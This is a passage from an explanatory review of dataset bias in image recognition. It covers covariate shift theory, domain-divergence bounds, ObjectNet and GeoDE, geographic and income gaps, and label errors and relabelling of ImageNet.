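| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 94% | 89% |

Rule A is better than rule B on the source but worse on the target. With only a handful of training images, the algorithm might pick B by luck, but with a million it will pick A, so more data from this source makes the wrong choice more certain. Weighting the source errors by *p*ₜ/*p*ₛ leads it to pick B instead. If the algorithm can also choose rule C, which is the best rule on both datasets, ordinary training will find it without weights.

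Shimodaira worked out the general version in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He studied models with a fixed set of parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A model class is misspecified if no choice of parameters reproduces the true *p*(*y* | *x*), as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The unweighted fit then converges to the best approximation for the source inputs, which may be a poor one for the target. Shimodaira showed that the best weights for a very large sample are the density ratio *p*ₜ/*p*ₛ if the class is misspecified, and equal weights if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best choice is between the two.

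Tian (2024) explains in lecture slides why a correct model class avoids the problem. At each *x*, the true *p*(*y* | *x*) has a higher expected log-likelihood than any alternative, because the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best on average, however often each input occurs. In a misspecified class, no parameters are best at every input, so the fit trades accuracy at some inputs for accuracy at others, and the source frequencies determine where it is accurate.

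*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result for a large set of problems with a correct model class. Unweighted maximum likelihood on source data matches the best error rate that any algorithm can guarantee, and *p*ₜ/*p*ₛ may be as large as it likes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess loss on the target shrinks in proportion to

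Tr(*I*ₜ *I*ₛ⁻¹)/*n*

where *I*ₛ and *I*ₜ, the Fisher information matrices, measure how precisely source and target data determine each parameter. The loss can therefore shrink very slowly if the target depends on parameters about which the source contains little information.

Whether a large neural network counts as correctly specified is debatable. Gogolashvili and colleagues analysed kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible functions. They found that even flexible models converge to the best fit for the source if the true function lies outside the class of functions they can represent, although a richer class usually leaves a smaller gap. They also describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019), in which importance weights affected a deep network early in training but stopped mattering once the network had separated the classes. This is plausibly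 because a network that gets every training image right has no errors left to trade between common and rare views. But it can still be wrong about kinds of image that the source barely contains.

The straight lines that Torralba and Efros found when they plotted error against training set size are hard to interpret. If their models were misspecified, the error of those trained on one dataset and tested on another should eventually level off above zero, but the datasets may have been too small to show this.

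### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that source and target agree about labels. They considered tasks with two classes and a learner that picks a classifier *h* from some class *H*. If εₛ(*h*) and εₜ(*h*) are its error rates on the source and the target, then

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

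The first term is the source error, which a held-out test set estimates. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of εₛ(*h*\*) + εₜ(*h*\*) that any single classifier *h*\* in *H* can reach. It is large if the datasets label similar images differently, or if *H* is too limited to handle both. (This λ has nothing to do with the exponent in the weighting formula.)

The middle term measures how different the images are. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree with each other at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. Half the divergence *d* is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in *H*. It does not depend on labels, and it misses any difference between the datasets that changes no pair's disagreement rate.

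The proof takes three steps. If *h* is wrong on a target image, then either *h*\* is wrong on it too or *h* and *h*\* disagree, so εₜ(*h*) is at most εₜ(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*h*\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

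To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to separate unlabelled source images from unlabelled target images. Their estimate of ½*d* is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the source images and on the target images. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, because the two error rates then add up to 1, and it is 1 if the classifier separates the datasets perfectly. In the pet example, the best classifier assigns every rare view to the target and every common view to the source. It is wrong on 10% of the source images and 40% of the target images, so ½*d* is 0.5.

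Here the bound guarantees an error of no more than 8.5% + 50% + λ, which is at least 58.5%. The actual error is 26%, and tossing a coin between cat and dog would be wrong only half the time. There are several reasons for such loose results:

- The divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers in *H*, and the trained model may behave nothing like them.
- Any detectable difference counts, including one that has no effect on the answer. If one dataset's images are all slightly sharper, a classifier may separate the datasets perfectly, which puts ½*d* at 1 and makes the bound useless.
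- Nobody can measure λ without target labels, and someone with plenty of those could simply measure the target error.
- The full theorem adds a term for the finite number of unlabelled images. For a linear classifier on 1,600 features with a million images from each dataset, this term alone is about 0.86 at 95% confidence.

The estimate also tends to be lower than *d*, so a bound that uses it in place of *d* is not guaranteed to hold. Finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable in general, and a worse one makes the datasets look more alike than they are. Even the best classifier gives only a simpler divergence that is never larger than *d*.

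Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. They did not expect meaningful numbers from these data, and for two of the product types, books and DVDs, the estimated divergence from the target (clothing reviews) was already well above ½. But product types with a larger estimated divergence gave larger errors on the target, so the estimate can help to rank possible sources even if it can't predict the size of a drop in accuracy.

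They extended the theory to learners that also have some labelled target examples. If *A* is the combined size of the divergence and λ, and *D* is the VC dimension of the class (a measure of its flexibility), the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data once there are more than *D*/*A*² labelled target examples. With values close to those in the review experiments, *D* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 examples. Above it, even an infinite amount of source data does more harm than good, according to the bound. In the experiments, distant source data did stop being useful once there was enough target data.

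### When no method can succeed

The bound is loose, but its last two terms are both necessary. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data needs both a small divergence and a small λ to guarantee low target error. Assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

In one of their examples, restated here for images, each image is a single brightness level on a very fine scale. The source contains only odd-numbered levels, all with label 0, and the target contains only even-numbered levels, all with label 1. Each classifier in *H* splits the scale at one point, assigning label 1 below it and 0 above. The divergence is tiny, because any range of brightness contains almost the same share of each dataset. Covariate shift also holds, since no level occurs with two different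 labels. Yet the classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost the whole target. The problem shows up only in λ, which is large because no classifier in *H* does well on both datasets.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this. A second target could have the same even-numbered levels, but with label 0 on all of them. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and the error rates of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two targets. So on at least one target, there is at least an even chance that the classifier is wrong at least half the time, however many images the learner has seen.

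The example is artificial, but two datasets of real photographs also almost never contain exactly the same image. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, almost any labelling of the two samples is consistent with covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption is useful only when combined with the assumption that similar images have similar labels, and its usefulness then depends on how similarity is defined.

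They also constructed two tasks in which importance weighting has opposite effects. In one version, the source covers brightness from 0 to 1 evenly, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training splits the scale at 0.7, which is wrong on only a tenth of the source, and gives every target image label 0. Weighting makes the algorithm consider only the source images above 0.9, so it gives every target image label 1. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target's true labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0, which is a concept shift. The available data is the same in both tasks, but a few labelled target images would distinguish them.

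### Splitting a drop by type of shift

With enough labelled target images to test the model, it becomes possible to estimate how much of a drop comes from different images and how much from different labels for similar images. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this. The difficulty is that a change in labels is visible only for images that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution, which is high where both datasets have many images and low where either has few:

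*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*ₛ(*x*) *p*ₜ(*x*) / (*p*ₛ(*x*) + *p*ₜ(*x*))

Let *r*ₛ(*x*) and *r*ₜ(*x*) be the model's expected loss on image *x* with the source's labels and with the target's. The rise in error is the sum of three differences:

1. the average of *r*ₛ over the shared distribution minus its average over the source (a change in images)
2. the average of *r*ₜ − *r*ₛ over the shared distribution (a change in labels given images)
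3. the average of *r*ₜ over the target minus its average over the shared distribution (a change in images)

In the pet example, the shared distribution is 76% common views and 24% rare ones, and the model's error on it is 13.3%. The second column below shows what happens if the target's annotators also follow a different rule, which raises the model's error on the target's common views from 5% to 15%.

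| Part of the drop, in points | Same labelling rule | Different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images, source to shared | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Labels given images | 0 | 7.6 |
| Images, shared to target | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Total | 17.5 | 21.5 |

The method reweights existing images because nobody can sample the shared distribution directly. As before, a classifier learns to separate the two datasets. With equal numbers of images from each, a source image gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and a target image gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from the source. Images that the classifier can't confidently assign to either dataset count the most in this comparison. The weights stay between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so they can't grow without bound as *p*ₜ/*p*ₛ can.

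Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, where they created the shifts themselves and so knew the right answer. They trained models to predict whether someone has a job and applied them to the general population. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, almost all of the roughly 17-point loss was in the third part, which covers kinds of people missing from the source. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data over-represented young people but still included older ones, the first part grew to 2 points, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

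They also applied it to identifying land use in satellite photographs, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. They used the numbers in a late layer of each network in place of the raw pixels. For an ordinary network, the three parts of the drop were 2.8, 0.0 and 4.6 points. For a network trained by adversarial alignment, which makes the features of source and target images hard to tell apart, they were 0.3, 5.3 and 1.5. Alignment had made the features more alike, as intended, but images with similar features now had different labels. The total drop was about 7 points for both networks.

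The photographs and labels were the same for both networks, so a change in how annotators labeled images can't explain the 5.3 points. The second part measures how labels differ between datasets for images that match on the analyst's chosen description, and it grows if that description leaves out something relevant. In another census test, a model trained in West Virginia did worse in Maryland, and this part accounted for 6.3 points of the loss because the data did not include education. Adding education raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, with no new data from Maryland.

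The method assumes that the two datasets overlap and that the separating classifier estimates its probabilities well. Both assumptions are doubtful for image datasets that a network can easily tell apart, where the shared distribution may consist of a few unusual pictures. Other definitions of the shared distribution give somewhat different numbers, though Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice. The method also requires a score that is an average over individual images, such as accuracy. Average precision is not such a score, so the method can't decompose the drops that Torralba and Efros measured in 2011.

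## How images are found and photographed

Capture bias is distortion from how people photograph objects, including how they frame them. Selection bias is distortion from how a dataset's builders later find and choose the pictures. Torralba and Efros suspect that photographers have much the same habits everywhere, which would make capture bias harder than selection bias to detect by testing a model on a second dataset.

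### From a search to a dataset

Many labelled datasets began with a list of English words. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) point out that some things, such as certain styles of clothing, may have no English name, so nobody searches for them. Words with exact translations can also bring up different pictures in each language. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different, although the paper only shows samples and doesn't measure the difference.

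A search engine then ranks the matches, so if a builder takes the top results, the ranking determines which images enter the dataset. Torralba and Efros suggest using search engines from several countries. They think it might be even better to start with a large unlabelled collection and pay people to label it, which avoids using a search word.

The hosting site matters because people choose what to upload. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, argue that people mostly share pictures they want others to see, so unusual angles, poor lighting and many ordinary objects are scarce. Sites also differ. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, compared three web-scale collections using automatic object detection and captioning. YFCC's Flickr photographs more often show outdoor and natural scenes with people, and are darker on average. DataComp's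 images, from the wider web, include many digital graphics.

The date of collection also limits a dataset, which can't contain a phone that went on sale after collection ended. Cai and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy on later satellite photographs, which suggests that even the view from above changes.

People then check the candidate pictures. If they reject every picture they find hard to recognise, the dataset's images end up easier to recognise than real-world scenes. Barbu and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling their checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules.

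Some dataset builders also filter images with a model, which can hide the failures they are looking for. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used one classifier to find relevant photographs from 15 countries for testing two others. If the filter failed to recognise a bridegroom in a picture, that picture would never have reached the test. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which probably makes the tested classifiers look better than they are.

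The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose half of all photographs of mugs are tidy and well lit, and these are twice as likely as the rest to get through each of uploading, ranking and checking. The odds that a photograph is tidy and well lit then rise from 1:1 to 8:1, so such photographs make up about 89% of the finished dataset, even though no single step was very selective.

### The usual view of a car or a mug

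Torralba and Efros looked at the cars that a classifier found most typical of each of five datasets. Caltech-101's cars were mostly shown from the side, and PASCAL's from less standard angles. LabelMe's cars resembled SUN09's but were often partly hidden by small objects. Many of ImageNet's were racing cars. The racing cars mostly reflect selection bias, which concerns which cars are in a dataset, while the side views reflect capture bias, which concerns how the cars were photographed.

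The best-known capture bias is that the object is almost always in the centre of the image. Torralba and Efros found a less obvious one when they searched Google Images for "mug" and saw that nearly all the mugs had the handle on the right. A developer can correct this by adding mirror images to the training set, although this also reverses any writing on the mugs. Small shifts and automatic crops can reduce the bias towards the centre. But flips and crops can't turn a photograph of a chair upright in a kitchen into one of the same chair on its side in a bathroom, so someone has to take that second photograph.

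### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues paid people to take such pictures. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that varied three things at random:

- the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- the camera's viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees)
- the object's rotation (one of 50)

The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and animated it turning into the required position. The worker then lined up the real object with the box on the screen. Barbu and colleagues avoided showing example photographs, which might have steered people towards a particular kind of chair. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

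Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many workers who lacked an object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The finished test set has 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. It has a selection bias of its own, because it leaves out objects that are too large, too small, dangerous or fixed to a wall. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on it.

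Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, whether they counted only the network's top guess or any of its top five. Later networks score far higher on ObjectNet. Seven people who named the objects in each scene were right about 95% of the time, so most of the pictures are readable.

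Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy to the three conditions they controlled (room, rotation and viewpoint). For each class, they ranked the rooms by the accuracy of a network called ResNet-152, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They also report that accuracy returns most of the way to its usual level when they keep only the better conditions.

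Ranking the conditions separately for each class weakens this analysis, because it produces a gap even from pure noise. Each class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. If the room made no difference and ResNet-152 kept its average accuracy of 29%, the best of the four rooms would still beat the worst by roughly 12 to 15 points by chance in a typical class. The same rough calculation gives 9 or 10 points for the three viewpoints. The observed gap for rooms is therefore hard to tell from chance, and the gap for viewpoints is only somewhat larger than chance would produce. Choosing the better conditions after seeing the results inflates the apparent recovery for the same reason.

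Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images, a one-time exception to their rule against training on the dataset. With 8 images per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 per class, which is half the dataset, it reached only 50%. On eleven other datasets, training on 8 images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the controls rather than a superficial peculiarity that a network could learn quickly.

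The retrained network can also serve as a rough substitute for a native model, although only its last layer was retrained. By that comparison, the imported model's shortfall is about 21 points (50 minus 29), or about half of the fall. The other half occurs because ObjectNet is a harder test, even for a model retrained on half of it.

### What happens when the objects are cropped

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, offered another explanation. ImageNet pictures usually show one object, while many ObjectNet pictures show several, and a network that names a table gets no credit if the label is the chair next to it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on only the boxed areas.

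With Borji's boxes, accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than the full-image results that Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own full-image results. His full-image scores may have been lower than theirs because he didn't average predictions over altered copies of each image. The smaller gain is therefore the safer estimate, though Borji expected a larger one if the original code were run on his boxes. His networks' accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from the same boxes with a different family of networks.

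Cropping removes other objects, but it also centres and enlarges the target, which undoes some capture bias, so it is unclear which bias the gain comes from correcting. Cropping also makes the task easier. Borji trained and tested one network on full images from ten classes of everyday scenes in another dataset, and a second network on cropped versions. The first was right on 67% of images and the second on 78%. Training and test images matched in both cases, so some of the gain on ObjectNet probably has nothing to do with ImageNet's bias towards single objects.

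A tight crop can also lower accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested networks on 96,051 tight crops of ImageNet's own images and found that accuracy was about 10% higher when the crop kept some of the surroundings. The wider crops left out objects that overlapped with others, so they may also have been easier. But if tight crops do lower accuracy for networks trained on whole photographs, that loss reduced Borji's gain, and clutter could lower accuracy by more than he measured.

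On the cautious estimate, cropping recovers between a quarter and a third of the fall in accuracy, and 25 to 35 points remain. Borji calculates that at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results. The remainder comes from rotation, viewpoint and room, but also from things that nobody controlled, such as unusual specimens, dim light, hands covering the object and a few wrong labels. Borji noticed all of these while drawing his boxes. Researchers can't use ObjectNet to separate these causes any further, because the workers didn't also photograph the same objects in the ordinary way. Those photographs would have shown how much of the fall comes from the unusual poses and how much from the objects and cameras in people's homes.

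ObjectNet is good evidence that networks of that period did much worse on household photographs than on ImageNet, but much weaker evidence of how much each habit of photographers contributed to the gap.

### Where the photographs come from

Geography is the best-measured part of selection bias. Shankar and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to identify the country of origin of images in ImageNet and Open Images. They could do this for roughly 2 million of the about 9 million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller share of those in ImageNet.

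| Share of the images they could place | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images sample. Images whose location is easy to identify may not be typical of the rest, but the remaining images would have to be very different for China and India to come anywhere near their share of the world's population.

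To test whether this affects recognition, Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad to find web pictures from their own communities. Classifiers trained on the two datasets gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower probability on the workers' pictures of bridegrooms than on the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them as chain mail. These comparisons measure the probability given to the right label, not accuracy, so they show the direction of the effect but not how many more mistakes a user would see.

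DeVries and colleagues measured the accuracy of five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. The test images were 20,455 photographs in 117 classes from Dollar Street, a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Annotators judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the label. This avoids penalising a system for using a synonym, though all the annotators lived in the United States.

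The six systems' average accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Income and country are hard to separate because poor homes in the collection are mostly in poor countries. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 2,221 images from India and found that accuracy still rose with income, so geography alone can't explain the gap.

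### GeoDE

Dollar Street does not establish whether photographs from poorer homes are just lower in quality. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) partly controlled for image quality by commissioning new pictures. More than 4,500 paid workers in six regions took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object. Each photograph had to show a single, unobstructed object in good light, filling at least a quarter of the frame. Each image cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time.

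They tested two models. One was a classifier trained on matching ImageNet classes. The other was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs and which can choose among class names without further training. Their accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | West Asia | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 69.4 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
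| CLIP | 84.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 85.8 |

Both models are about 7 percentage points more accurate on images from Europe than on images from Africa, although CLIP is much more accurate than the other model in every region. The gaps between regions are far larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia.

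Ramaswamy and colleagues checked these differences against chance by shuffling the images of each object into six random groups 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, the best or worst region fell outside the range that 95% of random groups produced. After a strict correction for testing 40 objects at once, 21 still did. But they had chosen objects that seemed likely to look different around the world, so a random list of household objects would probably show a smaller gap.

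Adding GeoDE images to ImageNet's training images improved results by 9.0% on Dollar Street and by 20.9% on held-out GeoDE images. The Dollar Street gain is better evidence that missing regions cause part of the problem, because a model can't achieve this gain by learning GeoDE's style of photography.

However, that style seems to matter a lot. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 13 classes that both datasets contain and measured how many images from one were needed to replace 250 from the other. On Dollar Street, 3,000 GeoDE images matched 250 native ones. On GeoDE, all 4,788 available Dollar Street images were not enough. An image from the other dataset was therefore worth less than a tenth of a native one, even though both datasets were meant to cover the world. Spreading the photographers across more countries does not remove the other biases.

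### Progress on standard benchmarks and on global images

Better models might not close the regional gap without new data. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that as models get better on ImageNet, their accuracy improves about 2.5 times as fast on standard robustness tests as on geographic ones. On the standard tests, which are mostly variants of ImageNet, accuracy improved by 62.75% on average, compared with 33.5% on GeoDE and 18.9% on Dollar Street.

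The comparison partly depends on how well early models did on each test. Accuracy has more room to rise on a benchmark where they did very badly than on one where they already did fairly well, and some of the ImageNet variants consist of pictures chosen because networks got them wrong. Slower progress on GeoDE shows that a gain on the standard tests is a poor predictor of the size of the gain on household photographs from other countries. Given these different starting points, however, it doesn't prove that work on better models neglects the rest of the world.

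### Different objects or different surroundings

A model might fail to recognize a toothbrush photographed in a poor home because the toothbrush looks different or because it isn't in a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues found examples of both but did not count them. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023). They used Dollar Street, where CLIP's accuracy with five guesses was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes.

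For each class, they chose the three images that another network had recognised most confidently. Annotators then compared about 14,000 images with these examples and ticked what was different, from a list of sixteen factors such as texture, shape, background and lighting. To see which factors go with mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues computed an error ratio:

error ratio = [*P*(factor | error) − *P*(factor)] / *P*(factor)

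A ratio of 0 means the factor is no more common among mistakes than among all images, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common.

In low-income homes, texture had the highest ratio, at 1.7. Annotators ticked it for 10.2% of images from these homes, compared with 2.0% from high-income ones. A rough wooden sofa, for example, differs in texture from an upholstered one in any room. Background was one of the most frequently ticked factors at every income level, but overall it was not among those most strongly linked to mistakes. The link was stronger for a few classes whose surroundings take up much of the picture. For African images of bathrooms and showers, background had the highest ratio.

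Differences in how objects look therefore seem to explain more of the income gap than differences in their surroundings. Photography also plays a part, since dark lighting and partly hidden objects were the other factors most associated with the gap. This fits the results from GeoDE, where a gap of 7 points remained even though the instructions ruled out both dark lighting and partly hidden objects. However, GeoDE compares regions rather than incomes.

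Annotators marked how each image differed from pictures that a network found easy, so some link between the marked differences and mistakes is built into the method. Retraining provides better evidence. A network trained to depend less on texture correctly classified 29.3% of the low-income images marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network, while its accuracy on all images rose by only 0.8 points. Low resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, so it does not explain the mistakes.

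CLIP dates from 2021, so none of these figures gives the size of the gap for the vision-language models of 2026.

Images with the same label sometimes show different objects. Dollar Street labels many things by what the household uses them for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed the labels of 18.1% of the images. When the researchers sent these images to people in several countries, those from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label about as often as outsiders did (49.1% and 46.8%), so local knowledge doesn't seem to settle these disputes.

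*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each Dollar Street image two descriptions, one for the object and one for its function. A straw mat previously labelled only "bed" is now also labelled "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". Under the old label, a model that answered "mat" was marked wrong, and the mistake counted towards the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households.

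## How labels and negative examples differ

A model can score lower on a different dataset because the makers of the two datasets followed different labelling rules. Torralba and Efros call this category bias, or label bias. Many categories have vague boundaries, so one annotator writes "grass" or "painting" where another writes "lawn" or "picture". One word can also cover different things, as "bat" and "saddle" do. In statistical terms this is a concept shift, and better photographs would not remove it.

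### When a right answer counts as wrong

ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists them among a handful of pairs that nobody can tell apart by eye. Suppose a source dataset labels all portable computers "laptop", while the target dataset uses both classes. A model trained on the source recognises 90 of 100 portable computers in either dataset. But the target's annotators labelled half of them "notebook", so the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, although it recognises portable computers equally well in both.

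If nothing in the pictures separates the two classes, a native model will also score about 45%, and the whole drop counts as a difference in difficulty. In practice, the two classes come from different searches, so their pictures may differ slightly. If the "notebook" pictures more often have a white background, a native model can learn this and might reach 65%. The imported model then scores 20 points lower than the native model for a reason unrelated to recognising computers.

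A target dataset that merges the source's classes is easier to deal with, because a tester can convert the model's answers. For example, Caltech-256's separate classes for tennis shoes and sneakers can both be converted to ImageNet's single class. The tester can't do this when the target's classes are finer than the source's, because the model's answers don't include the extra distinction.

Multimodal models, which take in images and text and reply in words, can also give answers that are not on the target's list. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave several of these models all 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from. Some answers still used other names. Earlier studies had marked such answers wrong, but replacing each one with the listed name closest in meaning raised accuracy by 0.2 to 10.1 points, depending on the model.

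For object detection, the evidence on how much naming matters is less clear. In the main tables of Chakraborty and colleagues, matching labels by meaning recovers only 0.012 to 0.036 mAP for each pair of datasets. But another table in the same paper lists gains of 0.25 and 0.15 for two pairs that gain less than 0.03 in the main tables. The small gains in the main tables are therefore weak evidence that naming matters little.

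### One label for several objects

Each ImageNet image has a single label, even if it shows several things. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains how the collection process determined that label. A search for "whippet" or "whippet dog" returned candidate pictures, all with the proposed label "whippet" before anyone looked at them. Crowd workers then saw a grid of candidates and selected every picture that contained a whippet. They did not know the other 999 classes and were instructed to ignore other objects. A worker can therefore easily accept a picture of a similar breed, and ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier alone.

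Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as a test set because its labels are public. They asked workers the same yes-or-no question about other plausible labels, drawn from the top predictions of ten networks. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

In a second task, workers saw the likely labels side by side and chose one for each object. They found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 images, over a fifth of the sample. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. Networks were roughly 10% less accurate on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

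This also affects models trained on other datasets. Tommasi and colleagues found that a model trained on Caltech-256 labeled some of ImageNet's umbrella and laptop images as people. ImageNet's pictures often include people, whatever their label, so some of these answers were probably correct.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. Six networks proposed labels for each image, and Beyer and colleagues kept the official label where all six agreed with it. Five people then judged the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images, seeing up to eight labels at once. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and Beyer and colleagues discarded the 3,163 images left without a label. An answer is correct if it matches any of the image's reassessed labels.

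| Source of the answers | Original labels | Reassessed labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels | 100% | 90.0% |

The last two networks' predictions match the reassessed labels slightly more often than the original labels do. Progress also looks slower on the reassessed labels. Each point gained on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the reassessed ones among the weaker half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

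Beyer and colleagues think that recent networks gained some of their accuracy by learning patterns in how the images were labelled. Most images with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that named one of the valid objects at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but the Noisy Student network matched it 71% of the time.

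Tsipras and colleagues found that networks beat random choice even on images where people thought the main object was not the labelled one, so naming the most prominent object doesn't fully explain the networks' success. A network may have learned, for example, that a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet is usually labelled "pickelhaube" (the helmet) rather than "military uniform". This raises its score on held-out ImageNet images but doesn't help on a dataset labelled differently, so it adds to the cross-dataset drop.

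### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for labelling mistakes in ten widely used test sets, six of them image datasets. They flagged an image if a trained model gave another class a much higher probability than the labelled one. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the official label, the model's alternative, both or neither.

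The method flagged 5,440 images in ImageNet's validation set, and workers did not confirm the official label for 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the set. For 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's alternative. For 597, most saw both objects, so the official label was incomplete rather than wrong. For the rest, most workers chose neither label or there was no majority. Nobody checked the images the method had not flagged, so the true number of errors is probably higher.

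The label error rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 1.5% for Caltech-256 and 5.8% for ImageNet. With differences of this size, even a perfect model can score a few points lower on one test set than on another. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the networks that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

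The latest relabelling, ReImageNet, found about twice as many errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes how seven trained annotators reviewed the 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including 3.8% on images that show none of the 1,000 classes. They also found more than one class in 33.3% of images, compared with 14.9% in the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected. Much of that increase comes from a more thorough search, since the annotators at first tried to label every visible object.

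The new labels make a large difference to some models and almost none to others:

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model | 72.5% | 77.6% |

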